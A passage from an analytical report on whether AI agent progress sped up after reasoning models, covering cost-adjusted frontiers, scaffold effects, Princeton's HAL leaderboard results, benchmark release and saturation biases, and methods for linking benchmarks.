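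Comparing one model with reasoning on and off would best isolate the effect of reasoning, and Princeton's clean airline results come close to this. GPT-5.2 scored 60.3% without reasoning and 67.7% at its highest reasoning setting, a gain of 0.3 log-odds units, although the two scores come from different rounds of the study. The gain amounts to about two of the 26 tasks, so it could be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the 1.0-unit rise in the best shop scores on the original τ-bench in the nine months after GPT-4o.

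## Comparing agents at equal cost and with the same scaffold

A benchmark's best score can rise because agents got better or because developers spent more on each task. Telling these apart requires running older and newer models in the same scaffold and recording the cost of each run. Nobody has published such a comparison with enough models from before September 2024 to measure the earlier pace. The closest studies mostly cover 2025 and 2026. In those studies, some of the recent gains came with higher spending, and changing the scaffold can affect scores more than changing the model.

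### How spending raises scores

The simplest way to raise an agent's accuracy without improving the model is to give it more attempts. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt and can tell when it has succeeded, allowing up to five attempts raises its success rate to 97%. It needs about two attempts per task on average, so the cost roughly doubles.

*AI Agents That Matter* tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The problems came with example tests, so an agent could check its code and retry. The researchers compared three published agents, which debugged their code or reflected on their mistakes, with a baseline that called GPT-4 up to five times and made its output slightly more random each time. The baseline was about as accurate as the best of the three. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than the baseline, and the third,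 LATS, cost over 50 times more. Their developers had never compared them with simple retrying, so nobody knew whether the elaborate designs helped.

Those agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before reasoning models existed, so spending inflated some early scores too. Correcting for cost can therefore lower the measured rate of progress both before and after reasoning models, and it isn't obvious which will fall more.

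Agents on websites and desktops usually have no tests to run, so their developers spend money in other ways, such as longer reasoning, more steps or several agents in parallel. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, reports that about 97% of the tokens were input, because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model at every step. This makes extra steps more expensive than they look. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, doubling a run from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the total input, from 55,000 tokens to 210,000.

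### A fair comparison, step by step

The analyst first fixes everything around the model: the prompts, tools, step limit, checker and any simulated customer. Every model then attempts the same tasks several times. For each run, the analyst records the cost in dollars and the number of new input tokens, cached input tokens (those the provider stored from an earlier step) and output tokens, including reasoning.

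The next step is to plot accuracy against cost for all the agents available at a given date and draw the cost frontier, which is the best accuracy achievable at each cost. The frontier can include mixtures of agents. If one agent costs $1 per task and solves 40%, and another costs $3 and solves 60%, using each on a random half of the tasks costs $2 per task and solves 50% on average. An agent that does worse than such a mixture at the same cost is not on the frontier.

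We can compare frontiers from two dates by their accuracy at the same budget or by their cost at the same accuracy. Each comparison gives one rate of progress, and testing for acceleration requires at least two rates, so it needs at least three dates. Here is an invented example with costs per task.

| | Start of 2024 | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the frontier | $1.00, 30% | $0.25, 30%; $1.00, 45% | $0.06, 30%; $0.50, 58%; $3.00, 70% |
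| Best score at any price | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| Best score for $1.00 | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Lowest cost of a 30% score | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.06 |

At a budget of $1.00 per task, progress didn't speed up: the best score rises by 0.65 log-odds units in the first year and 0.62 in the second. A buyer in 2026 could score about 60% at that budget by using the leading agent, which costs $3.00 per task, on a fifth of the tasks and the $0.50 agent on the rest. The cost of a 30% score also falls at a steady rate, about fourfold each year. The best score at any price rises by 0.65 units and then 1.05, an apparent speed-up of about 60%, but the leading agent of 2026 costs three times as much as its predecessor.

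The right measure of cost depends on the question. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends dollars for companies choosing a product. For scientific comparisons of models, it recommends measures that don't change when prices do. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, so the same run now costs a fifth as much. Token counts avoid that problem, but they count a token from a small model the same as one from a large model, which takes far more computation to produce. An analyst should report both tokens and dollars, using one dated price list for the dollar figures.

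Cost comparisons also have to account for caching. The forty tasks in *CFAgentBench*, attempted five times each, used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, which would cost about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8. If 90% of the input came from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, the cost would be about $17, ignoring any charge for storing the tokens. Comparing an old cost without caching to a new one with it would show a more than threefold saving even if the model were no better.

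### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the largest attempt so far to compare agents in this way. The study covers 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at a task, by 9 models on 9 benchmarks, and cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run. The researchers ran every agent through the same software, which recorded tokens and costs, and used model prices as of 24 September 2025.

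Higher spending often did not improve results. The most expensive model was on the cost frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. When the researchers counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks rather than one.

On six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. Some of the rise in best scores may therefore have come from greater token use, although a correlation across models doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the higher accuracy.

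The study also compared lower and higher reasoning settings of the same model, using three Claude models and o4-mini. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it sounds, because the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean. Most results also came from a single run. If more reasoning really added five percentage points on a 50-task benchmark, one run at each setting would show no improvement about a third of the time.

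A higher reasoning setting doesn't always cost more, so researchers have to measure cost directly. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $56 without reasoning and $16 with the high setting, presumably because it took fewer steps. It scored slightly lower with the high setting, 13.1% against 16.7%.

### Same model, different scaffold

On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use scored 40.0% for $1,577, about nine times as much. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, explaining the gap also requires results for GPT-5 in Browser Use and Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct.

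| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

Most of the difference in cost came from the scaffold. Moving from SeeAct to Browser Use multiplied GPT-5's cost by more than four and Claude Sonnet 4's by more than six. Switching between the two models changed the cost by a factor of 1.4 in SeeAct and 2.1 in Browser Use. GPT-5 ranked higher in SeeAct, but Claude Sonnet 4 ranked higher in Browser Use.

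Using the same scaffold for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison neutral. A scaffold written for the models of 2024 may hold back later ones, while a newer scaffold may demand skills that earlier models lacked. Princeton University's *HAL* website gives an example from CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the scaffold the researchers had been using, and after correcting some grading errors by hand, they declared the benchmark solved. Tests in the old scaffold alone would have missed most of that progress.

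The best compromise is to run every model in at least two scaffolds, one simple and one strong, and check whether the pace of progress changes in both. Results from each developer's own scaffold measure what the industry can achieve, but not how much the models contribute.

HAL's GAIA results allow one comparison at a fixed budget. In the general-purpose scaffold, the best result under $180 from a model released in February 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 64.2%, which cost $122. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, scored 74.5% for $178. The gain over those seven months was 0.5 log-odds units, with a margin of about 0.5 either way on 165 questions. This comparison assumes that the scaffold didn't change between the runs. Both models came out after reasoning models arrived, so the result is evidence only about the pace of progress since then.

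### The airline tasks in two scaffolds

HAL's results on the original τ-bench airline tasks illustrate what such a table can and can't establish. Princeton's airline leaderboard ranks agents from two scaffolds together. Tool Calling lets the model call the airline's functions directly, while the general-purpose scaffold also lets it browse the web and run code. The table separates the two scaffolds and gives the total cost of all 50 tasks.

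| Model | Release | Tool Calling | General-purpose scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 44%, $15 | 56%, $42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | March 2025 | 44%, $5 | 18%, $11 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36%, $8 | 16%, $18 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 54%, $15 | 20%, $45 |
| o4-mini, high effort | April 2025 | 56%, $11 | 18%, $21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 50%, $70 | 54%, $180 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 48%, $24 | 30%, $53 |

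The combined ranking puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini first at 56%, followed by o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 54%, with GPT-5 at 48%. The scores don't rise with release date, but this is weak evidence that agents stopped improving in 2025 because the ranking mixes scaffolds. The two 56% scores come from different scaffolds, and o4-mini falls to 18% in the one where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best.

Scores within a single scaffold show no clear trend either. With Tool Calling, the two August models scored 4 and 6 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lower than o4-mini. A score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points. If agents had improved by 0.5 log-odds units in those six months, a rate of 1 unit a year, a score of 44% would have risen to 56%, and one run of each model would detect that change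 only about one time in five. The table therefore can't rule out a large gain. The faulty tasks described earlier make a real gain even harder to detect because they hold down the scores of good agents.

More runs would reduce the error from chance differences between attempts, but not the error from having only 50 tasks. HAL could rarely afford repeat runs. Its later figures suggest that single results can be badly off for other reasons too. On 307 competitive programming problems, o4-mini at low effort scored 30.9% in the paper and 53.1% in the website's ranking. Chance can't explain a gap that large on so many problems, so the set-up or the scoring must have changed.

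### The scaffold with leaked answers

The airline results originally included a third scaffold from τ-bench's official code. It showed the model worked examples before each task, a common technique called few-shot prompting. The Princeton researchers had spent about $1,000 on these runs when they found that the file of examples contained tasks from the test.

They found the leak by reading logs with Docent, a program that uses a language model to search the records of runs for behaviour a researcher describes. They checked samples of the flags by hand and agreed with 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark. They then excluded the few-shot results from the study. The leaderboard's changelog records the removal on 8 December 2025.

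Running every model in the same scaffold would not have solved this problem, because newer models might make better use of leaked examples than older ones, and the leak would then look like progress. The log review also found eight cases in which an agent had come across AssistantBench's answers online. Accuracy and cost figures would not have revealed either problem.

### Cheaper tokens and fewer tokens

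The cost of a task is the number of tokens times the price per token, summed over the types of token. Matching an old score can therefore become cheaper because the price per token falls, because the agent uses fewer tokens, or both.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. The set of models behind that median changed over time and includes many small ones, and leading models cost much more. Part of the decline still reflects technical progress, since a small new model can often match a large old one. But a price cut on an unchanged model, like the one for o3, is not evidence that agents improved.

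*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Records can become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls by a factor of 10 but a new record takes 100 times as many tokens, the record costs 10 times as much.

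The researchers also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost. They fitted one trend in log-odds against time alone and another against both time and the logarithm of the benchmark's cost. These are their results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Log-odds a year | Log-odds a year at constant cost | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
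| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 1.30 | 0.68 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 2.60 | 2.20 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 1.10 | 0.89 | 13 |

Rising cost accounts for almost half of the trend on the science questions but about a fifth on software repair, the only one of the three benchmarks in which the model works as an agent. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it can improve a model without directly making it more expensive to use. If other agent tasks resemble software repair, higher spending explains a minor part of their recent gains.

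The estimate for software repair is weak, however. With only 13 data points, the standard error on the constant-cost trend is 0.33. The price of a given score on that benchmark fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32, so it may not have fallen at all. The study also fits a single constant rate to the whole period, which includes several months before o1-preview, so it measures how fast progress was at constant cost but not whether progress sped up.

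Rising costs at the frontier can also reflect longer tasks rather than less efficient agents. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's chart of time horizons leaves out cost. If an agent spends $1 on a task that takes a person ten minutes and $12 on one that takes two hours, its cost per task rises twelvefold, but its cost per hour of human work stays at $6. For time horizons, cost per hour is therefore a better measure than cost per task.

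### Newer models with the same token budget

The best evidence on token use is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. They used one scaffold to run three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released from May 2025 to March 2026. The main tests covered programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and they added earlier results from cybersecurity tests of a partly different set of models. The limit for each attempt was at least 5 million tokens, and models could submit an answer many times.

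The researchers split progress into ability, consistency and token efficiency. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, counting a task only if the model solved it in at least two attempts. They solved those tasks more consistently on five benchmarks and used fewer output tokens per solved task on four. The efficiency gains on those four remained when the researchers considered only tasks that every model could solve. So newer models reach some old results with fewer tokens, which falling prices can't explain. But greater ability and consistency contributed more to progress than lower token use did.

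The study also found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, which is a problem for comparisons at one fixed budget. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than later ones did. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average, while nearly doubling an already large limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, added only 0.3 points. An analyst who uses a small budget could miss much of the recent progress, but older models may not benefit from the extra tokens in a large one. The comparison should therefore cover a range of budgets, and a claim of acceleration is more convincing if it holds at most of them.

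These scores are more generous than usual, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the main runs it was told whether each answer was right. That matters less for comparing the models, since they were all tested under the same conditions. The more serious limitation is that none of the tests involves websites, desktops or customers, and all the models had reasoning training.

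### The runs nobody has done

HAL has the same gap. The oldest model in its tables came out in January 2025. Some of its models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, don't reason at length, but they are also from 2025 and can't substitute for the models of 2023 and 2024. Princeton has paused adding new models to the leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability. The OpenHands Index, which *EarlyEval* (2026) uses to show how expensive testing has become, records dollar costs for recent models using one scaffold on five benchmarks, including GAIA.

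The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues comes closest to making this comparison. It uses one scaffold per benchmark, but it includes too few models from before o1-preview, and it measures how much an agent's cost varies between runs rather than how high it is.

A proper test would run perhaps four leading models from 2023 to mid-2024 and four later ones in the same two scaffolds, with several attempts per task and full records of token use. This would be cheap for customer service, where the Tool Calling runs in the airline table cost about $21 per model on average. At similar prices, five runs each of eight models in that scaffold would cost about $850. Online-Mind2Web runs are more expensive, averaging over $450 each in HAL, so the same number of runs would cost about $18,000.

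Access to the old models may be a bigger obstacle than money. HAL's researchers found that one provider had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, and that OpenAI's newer models had dropped an option that many scaffolds relied on. Open-weight models avoid the first problem because researchers can store and run their own copies. The best open models of 2023 and 2024 were weaker than the best closed ones, but testing them against their successors would still show whether open models began to improve faster.

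## Correcting for when benchmarks and models are released

A benchmark can show a change of pace in late 2024 only if it also covers the period before then, and most agent benchmarks are too new. Researchers also tend to publish a benchmark when agents do badly on it and drop it once agents do well, while AI companies choose when to release models and which scores to report. These choices can make steady progress look like acceleration or hide a real change of pace.

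### How little of the record predates September 2024

The table counts months up to the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and treats a score of 90% as near-saturation. It leaves out the Berkeley leaderboard, whose overall score has changed meaning with each version. The third version of τ-bench, τ³-Bench, appears in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026).

| Benchmark | Release | Best score at release | Months before o1-preview | First score of 90% | Successor |
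|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | 14.4% | 13 | None (73.2% in February 2026) | WebArena Verified |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12.2% | 5 | July 2026, on the repaired version | OSWorld 2.0 |
| τ-bench | June 2024 | 61.2% shop, 35.2% airline | 3 | None (81.2% and 58.4% in February 2025) | τ²-bench |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 | 51.5% | 0 | April 2026 | None, though BrowseComp-Plus reuses its questions |
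| Online-Mind2Web | April 2025 | 61.3% | 0 | March 2026 | None |
| τ²-bench, telecom | June 2025 | 49% | 0 | August 2025 | τ³-Bench |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 0 | None | None |

None of these benchmarks meets the minimum suggested earlier of about five records over two years on each side of the break, though WebArena comes closest. OSWorld had so few early scores that estimating its old pace required a result from October 2024. τ-bench and Online-Mind2Web tested some older agents, which extends their data back to 2023 and early 2024, but only for a few agents each.

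BrowseComp and Online-Mind2Web took about a year to reach 90%, compared with 27 months for the older OSWorld, but they started above 50%, so the shorter time isn't evidence of acceleration. In log-odds, OSWorld's record score rose by about 1.9 units a year over its whole run. The records on the other two rose by 1.8 to 1.9 units a year, counting from the release of the agents that set their first records. Only the record on the telecom tasks rose much faster.

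### How steady progress can look like a series of take-offs

In this example, the best agent improves by exactly 2 log-odds units every year. Every two years, researchers publish a new benchmark on which the best agent scores 5%, and they retire each benchmark once agents pass 95%.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 5% | 28% | 74% | 96% | | | |
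| Second benchmark | | | 5% | 28% | 74% | 96% | |
| Third benchmark | | | | | 5% | 28% | 74% |

On every benchmark, the best score rises by 23 points in the first year and 46 in the second. Someone who always follows the newest benchmark will therefore repeatedly see progress double in speed, although the pace never changes. Averaging the benchmarks in use doesn't help, because the average climbs to 62% in year 3 and falls to 40% in year 4, when a new benchmark replaces the solved one.

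Converting the scores to log-odds removes the false acceleration here, since every yearly gain is then 2 units. But it can't supply the missing scores from before the second benchmark came out. A year before its release, the best agent would have scored 0.7% on it, or about two tasks out of 300. A year earlier, the best agent would probably have solved none. Even if researchers later run old agents on a benchmark this hard, the scores can't show how quickly agents were improving then.

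### Which tasks become benchmarks

Log-odds also don't correct for an artificially low first score. Designers often discard questions that current models can answer, as OpenAI did for BrowseComp, and this lowers the scores of the models used for screening. If screening reduced the first score in the example from 5% to 2%, the first-year gain would be 2.9 units instead of 2, while the second-year gain would still be 2. This creates a false jump between the screening models and their successors. When the screening models predate reasoning models, the false jump appears at the same date an analyst is testing for a speedup.

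Screening may also lower the scores of models related to those used for screening. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes filtering language-comprehension questions against models of different strengths. Filtering with stronger models lowered the scores of all the models tested. On two sets of questions, the scores fell between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few answers could change the ranking. The researchers warn that such a test can be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the one used for filtering.

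Benchmark designers may also choose kinds of tasks they expect AI to master soon. METR says this may be true of the nine benchmarks it compared, in which case its comparison covers only fields with fast progress. It also points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Both effects make progress look faster than it is on computer work in general. They probably inflate the later pace more than the earlier one, because most of these benchmarks came out after agent training had begun.

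*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of METR's time horizon. It argues that a steady exponential trend follows almost automatically, because METR adds only models that are likely to set a record and uses tasks that developers are trying to improve on. The point about tasks is reasonable, but the point about models is less convincing. Restricting the data to record-setting models is normal when the question is about the best systems. The curve that METR fits to each model's results also doesn't use the model's release date, so the method doesn't force the horizon to double at regular intervals.

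Finding tasks that agents fail has also become harder. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* recalls that it used to be very easy to make a benchmark on which models scored zero, whereas designers now need ingenuity and sometimes guess wrong. Newer benchmarks may therefore focus on unusual weaknesses of current agents. If labs can fix those weaknesses quickly, scores will rise sharply after a benchmark's release without a similar improvement on other tasks.

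### Which scores exist

Missing scores for older models can make progress seem to speed up or slow down when it did neither. Suppose the best log-odds were −2 in March 2023, −1 in March 2024 and 0 in March 2025, a steady gain of 1 per year. If nobody tested the best model of March 2024 and the record contains a weaker one at −1.5 instead, the yearly gain seems to triple from 0.5 to 1.5. If the record instead lacks the best model of March 2023 and contains one at −2.5, the yearly gain seems to fall from 1.5 to 1.

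METR found signs of this in its own data. The AIME mathematics exam scores it collected online showed a steeper trend than Epoch AI's tests on a mock AIME, probably because the online data lacked models from early 2024. On LiveCodeBench, the earliest score came from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better.

Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, or 10.3% of the possible combinations. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, had 64.2% of the possible scores on its 14 benchmarks. A company has an obvious reason to omit a benchmark on which its new model did poorly, so the gaps in published scores could add bias as well as noise.

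Nobody has a good way to correct for release timing yet. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports an attempt using an archive of published machine-learning results. The method needs something that affects whether a score gets published but not the score itself, such as a page limit, and the archive had no such information. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated bias hit the limit of its possible range. In the other fits, it was strongly positive for one pair of image-recognition datasets and strongly negative for machine translation, so even its direction is uncertain.

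Selective reporting probably distorts averages more than records, since a company that beats the record will usually announce it. But companies can also choose how to measure success. On OSWorld 2.0, the best agent at release completed 20.6% of the tasks. Two months later, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) listed a best score of 70.6% without specifying the measure. That figure is a partial score, and the best partial score at release was 54.8%, so the rise on the same measure was about 16 points rather than 50. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) notes that the benchmark's tasks and grading changed in August 2026, and that Google's 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best of three runs.

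### Training for the test

Once a benchmark becomes popular, labs may train their models on similar tasks. If only models released after the break had this training, progress on the benchmark will speed up more than progress on comparable work that labs don't measure.

Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later. The first group had nine benchmarks on which at least one major lab had reported results, and the second had ten on which none had. They estimated every model's ability separately from each group. The estimates from the first group were higher by 0.12 units on their scale, or two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so the result could be due to chance.

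This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect on agent benchmarks. OSWorld is one of the few desktop or web benchmarks in the data, and the 38 benchmarks in the wider study don't include BrowseComp, WebArena or τ-bench. The test would also fail to detect training that improved models on a whole type of task, because that would raise scores on both reported and unreported benchmarks.

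### Retirement at saturation

When labs stop reporting scores on a benchmark, later progress on it can't be measured. Comparable scores on τ-bench's original shop tasks stop in February 2025, five months after o1-preview, which is too soon to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change. Retirement also affects which benchmarks an analyst is likely to examine, because those still in use are the ones on which agents improved slowly or had a lot of room to improve. Looking only at these would include WebArena, leave out the telecom tasks and understate the pace. Looking only at famous solved benchmarks would overstate it.

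Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models score close to the highest level seen so far and the test can't reliably tell them apart. Their index is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. S is 1 when the five leading models are tied, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

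The result depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so BrowseComp's 1,266 questions count as about 36. With that sample size, five of the highest BrowseComp scores, excluding multi-agent runs, range from 90.1% to 91.5% and give an S of 0.96. With all 1,266 questions, S is 0.23, which they would call low. When they made this change themselves, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking remained similar. The count of 29 is therefore less reliable than the finding that older and smaller benchmarks tend to be more saturated.

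Keeping a nearly saturated test in use causes a different problem: as on the capabilities index, methodological choices affect the newest scores most. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a correction to the fitting method lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. At a doubling time of about four months, a 20% cut equals almost six weeks of progress.

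### When models come out

The best available score lags behind what labs can achieve because it stays flat between releases. If labs release a new record-holder every six months, the current one is three months old on average. If they start releasing one every two months, its average age falls to one month. This change gives the best available score a one-time gain of two months' progress. At 1.8 log-odds units a year, that is 0.3 units, so if the change happens within a year, that year's pace looks 17% faster.

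More releases also raise the record score by chance. Suppose each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 log-odds units. On average, the best score from two equally good models will be 0.11 units above their true ability, and the best from six will be 0.25 units above it. Testing six models instead of two therefore raises the record by an extra 0.14 units, or almost a month of progress, even if the models are no better. Frequent releases also make the record smoother by replacing a few large steps with many small ones, which can make the fitted slope look more certain than it is.

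The delay between training and release makes the date of any break in the trend uncertain. GPT-4's initial training ended about seven months before its release in March 2023. If such delays shrank from seven months to three over one year, that year's releases would reflect 16 months of development, and progress would look a third faster than it was. Labs also introduced the new training in different products at different times, so an analyst should test a range of plausible break dates, chosen in advance.

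For agents, the analyst must also choose between the release date of the agent and that of its underlying model. AgentOccam-Judge set its WebArena record in October 2024 with a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April. o1-preview came out between those dates, so the choice determines whether the result falls before or after the break. If Jace AI's agent is excluded, this shifts 0.35 log-odds units of progress across the break. METR uses the main model's date, which makes sense for measuring models. The agent's own date is better for measuring what people could build at a given time.

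### Epoch AI's four versions of the data

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check whether release patterns had affected its results. The last column shows what each method would give for BrowseComp on 1 September 2025. By then, ChatGPT agent held the record at 68.9% and GPT-5 had scored 54.9%. The next record, 77.9%, came three months after that date.

| Version | What it includes | What it corrects | BrowseComp on 1 September 2025 |
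|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting releases | Each model that beat all earlier ones, on its release date | Weak models released late, which would pull the trend down | No data point |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants, and the habit of keeping only lucky high scores | No data point on that day (latest is GPT-5 at 54.9%) |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Busy periods counting for more than quiet ones | 68.9% |
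| Daily interpolated | A straight line between one record and the next | Frequent releases looking like faster progress | About 72% |

Using named releases can miss the real record, as it does here. The daily versions turn a handful of tests into hundreds of data points, so treating each day as independent evidence would make the trend look far too certain. Interpolation also requires knowing the next record, so it works only in hindsight. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions, so release frequency alone is unlikely to have produced the acceleration it found. None of the four corrects for the choice of benchmarks or for missing scores.

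### Testing old models again

The most direct remedy is to run old models on new tests, as Xue and colleagues did with Online-Mind2Web. METR also retested models when it replaced its set of tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because the estimates for older models went down. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of models overlapped but weren't identical. Still, it suggests that changing the tasks can shift even a careful estimate of the earlier pace by about a quarter.

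Retesting works best on a benchmark with some tasks that old models can solve. New benchmarks could include a range of easier tasks, even if those tasks no longer distinguish between the best agents. Developers could also publish results for each task, so that other researchers could later remove broken tasks and recalculate every score.

It also helps to choose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Researchers could decide now which benchmarks, models and scaffolds they will use over the next three years, then report all the results, including those that show no change. They would need a rule for retiring benchmarks, such as replacing one once the best score passes 90% and testing agents on both the old and new benchmarks for a year.

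Keeping some tasks secret prevents models from memorising the answers. It doesn't stop labs from training on similar tasks, and Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private tests were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing tasks regularly. That helps distinguish current models, but new scores can't be compared with old ones unless some agents take both versions.

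### Linking benchmarks through shared models

If several agents have taken the same two benchmarks, an analyst can use their scores to convert results from one benchmark to the other.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 30% | Not tested |
| Agent A | 60% | 10% |
| Agent B | 80% | 27% |

Agent B leads agent A by 0.98 log-odds units on the old benchmark and 1.20 on the new one, so one unit on the old benchmark corresponds to about 1.2 on the new one. The early agent trails agent A by 1.25 units on the old benchmark. This converts to 1.54 units on the new benchmark, which implies a score of about 2%. The analyst can use this estimate to extend the new benchmark's record back in time without running the early agent on it.

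Two shared agents are too few for a reliable estimate, however. If the new benchmark has 100 tasks, agent A could easily have solved six instead of ten by chance. That would put the early agent 2.2 units behind instead of 1.5 and raise the estimated old pace by almost half.

Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to many benchmarks at once, using the item response model described earlier. They found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale. When they dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also looked for a change of pace and estimated that the rate nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

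They also tested the search on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The simulations also gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, whereas real companies choose which scores to report. The finding is weak evidence by itself, but it is a good reason to look for acceleration with other methods. The researchers also recommend using the search as a prompt for further investigation.

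Splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its influence on the results. Lin and Lin address this by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they added duplicate benchmarks to the data, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weighting. They also predicted rankings on unseen benchmarks better with all the eligible benchmarks than with ten selected ones. This supports keeping retired benchmarks in the data, since a test that is too easy for today's models may still distinguish between older models.

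### Why linking is harder for agents

All these methods attribute a score to the model, but an agent's score also depends on its scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that scaffolds have an especially large effect on weaker models' scores. The older agents, which are used to estimate the earlier pace of progress, are therefore the hardest to place on a common scale. Ho and colleagues left out agents built for one benchmark, partly because such agents rarely have scores on others, but much of their outside data still mixes scaffolds. The same problem affects current comparisons. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the OSWorld-Verified scores it lists may come from scaffolds designed for particular models.

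Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, propose a way to separate the two. The same combination of model and scaffold rarely appears on several leaderboards, but the same model or the same scaffold often does. They estimate an ability for each and add them together:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β),

where β is the difficulty of the task. If one leaderboard has model A in scaffold X and another has model A in scaffold Y, model A connects them. On two programming benchmarks, this predicted the results of new combinations better than simply using each task's average success rate.

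Adding the two abilities assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. The Online-Mind2Web results in the previous section don't fit that assumption, since GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold and lost to it in the other. The method also excludes agents that use several models or don't disclose which one they use. On WebArena, that would remove Jace AI's agent, CUGA, DeepSky Agent, ScribeAgent and OpAgent, more than a third of the record described earlier.

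Changes within a benchmark weaken the link further. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the current version of τ²-bench includes more than 75 corrections to the shop and airline tasks. It also excludes crashed runs from the score by default. An agent that solves 72 of 100 tasks and crashes on ten would score 80% under this rule and 72% if crashes counted as failures. An analyst should treat such versions as separate benchmarks and link them the same way.

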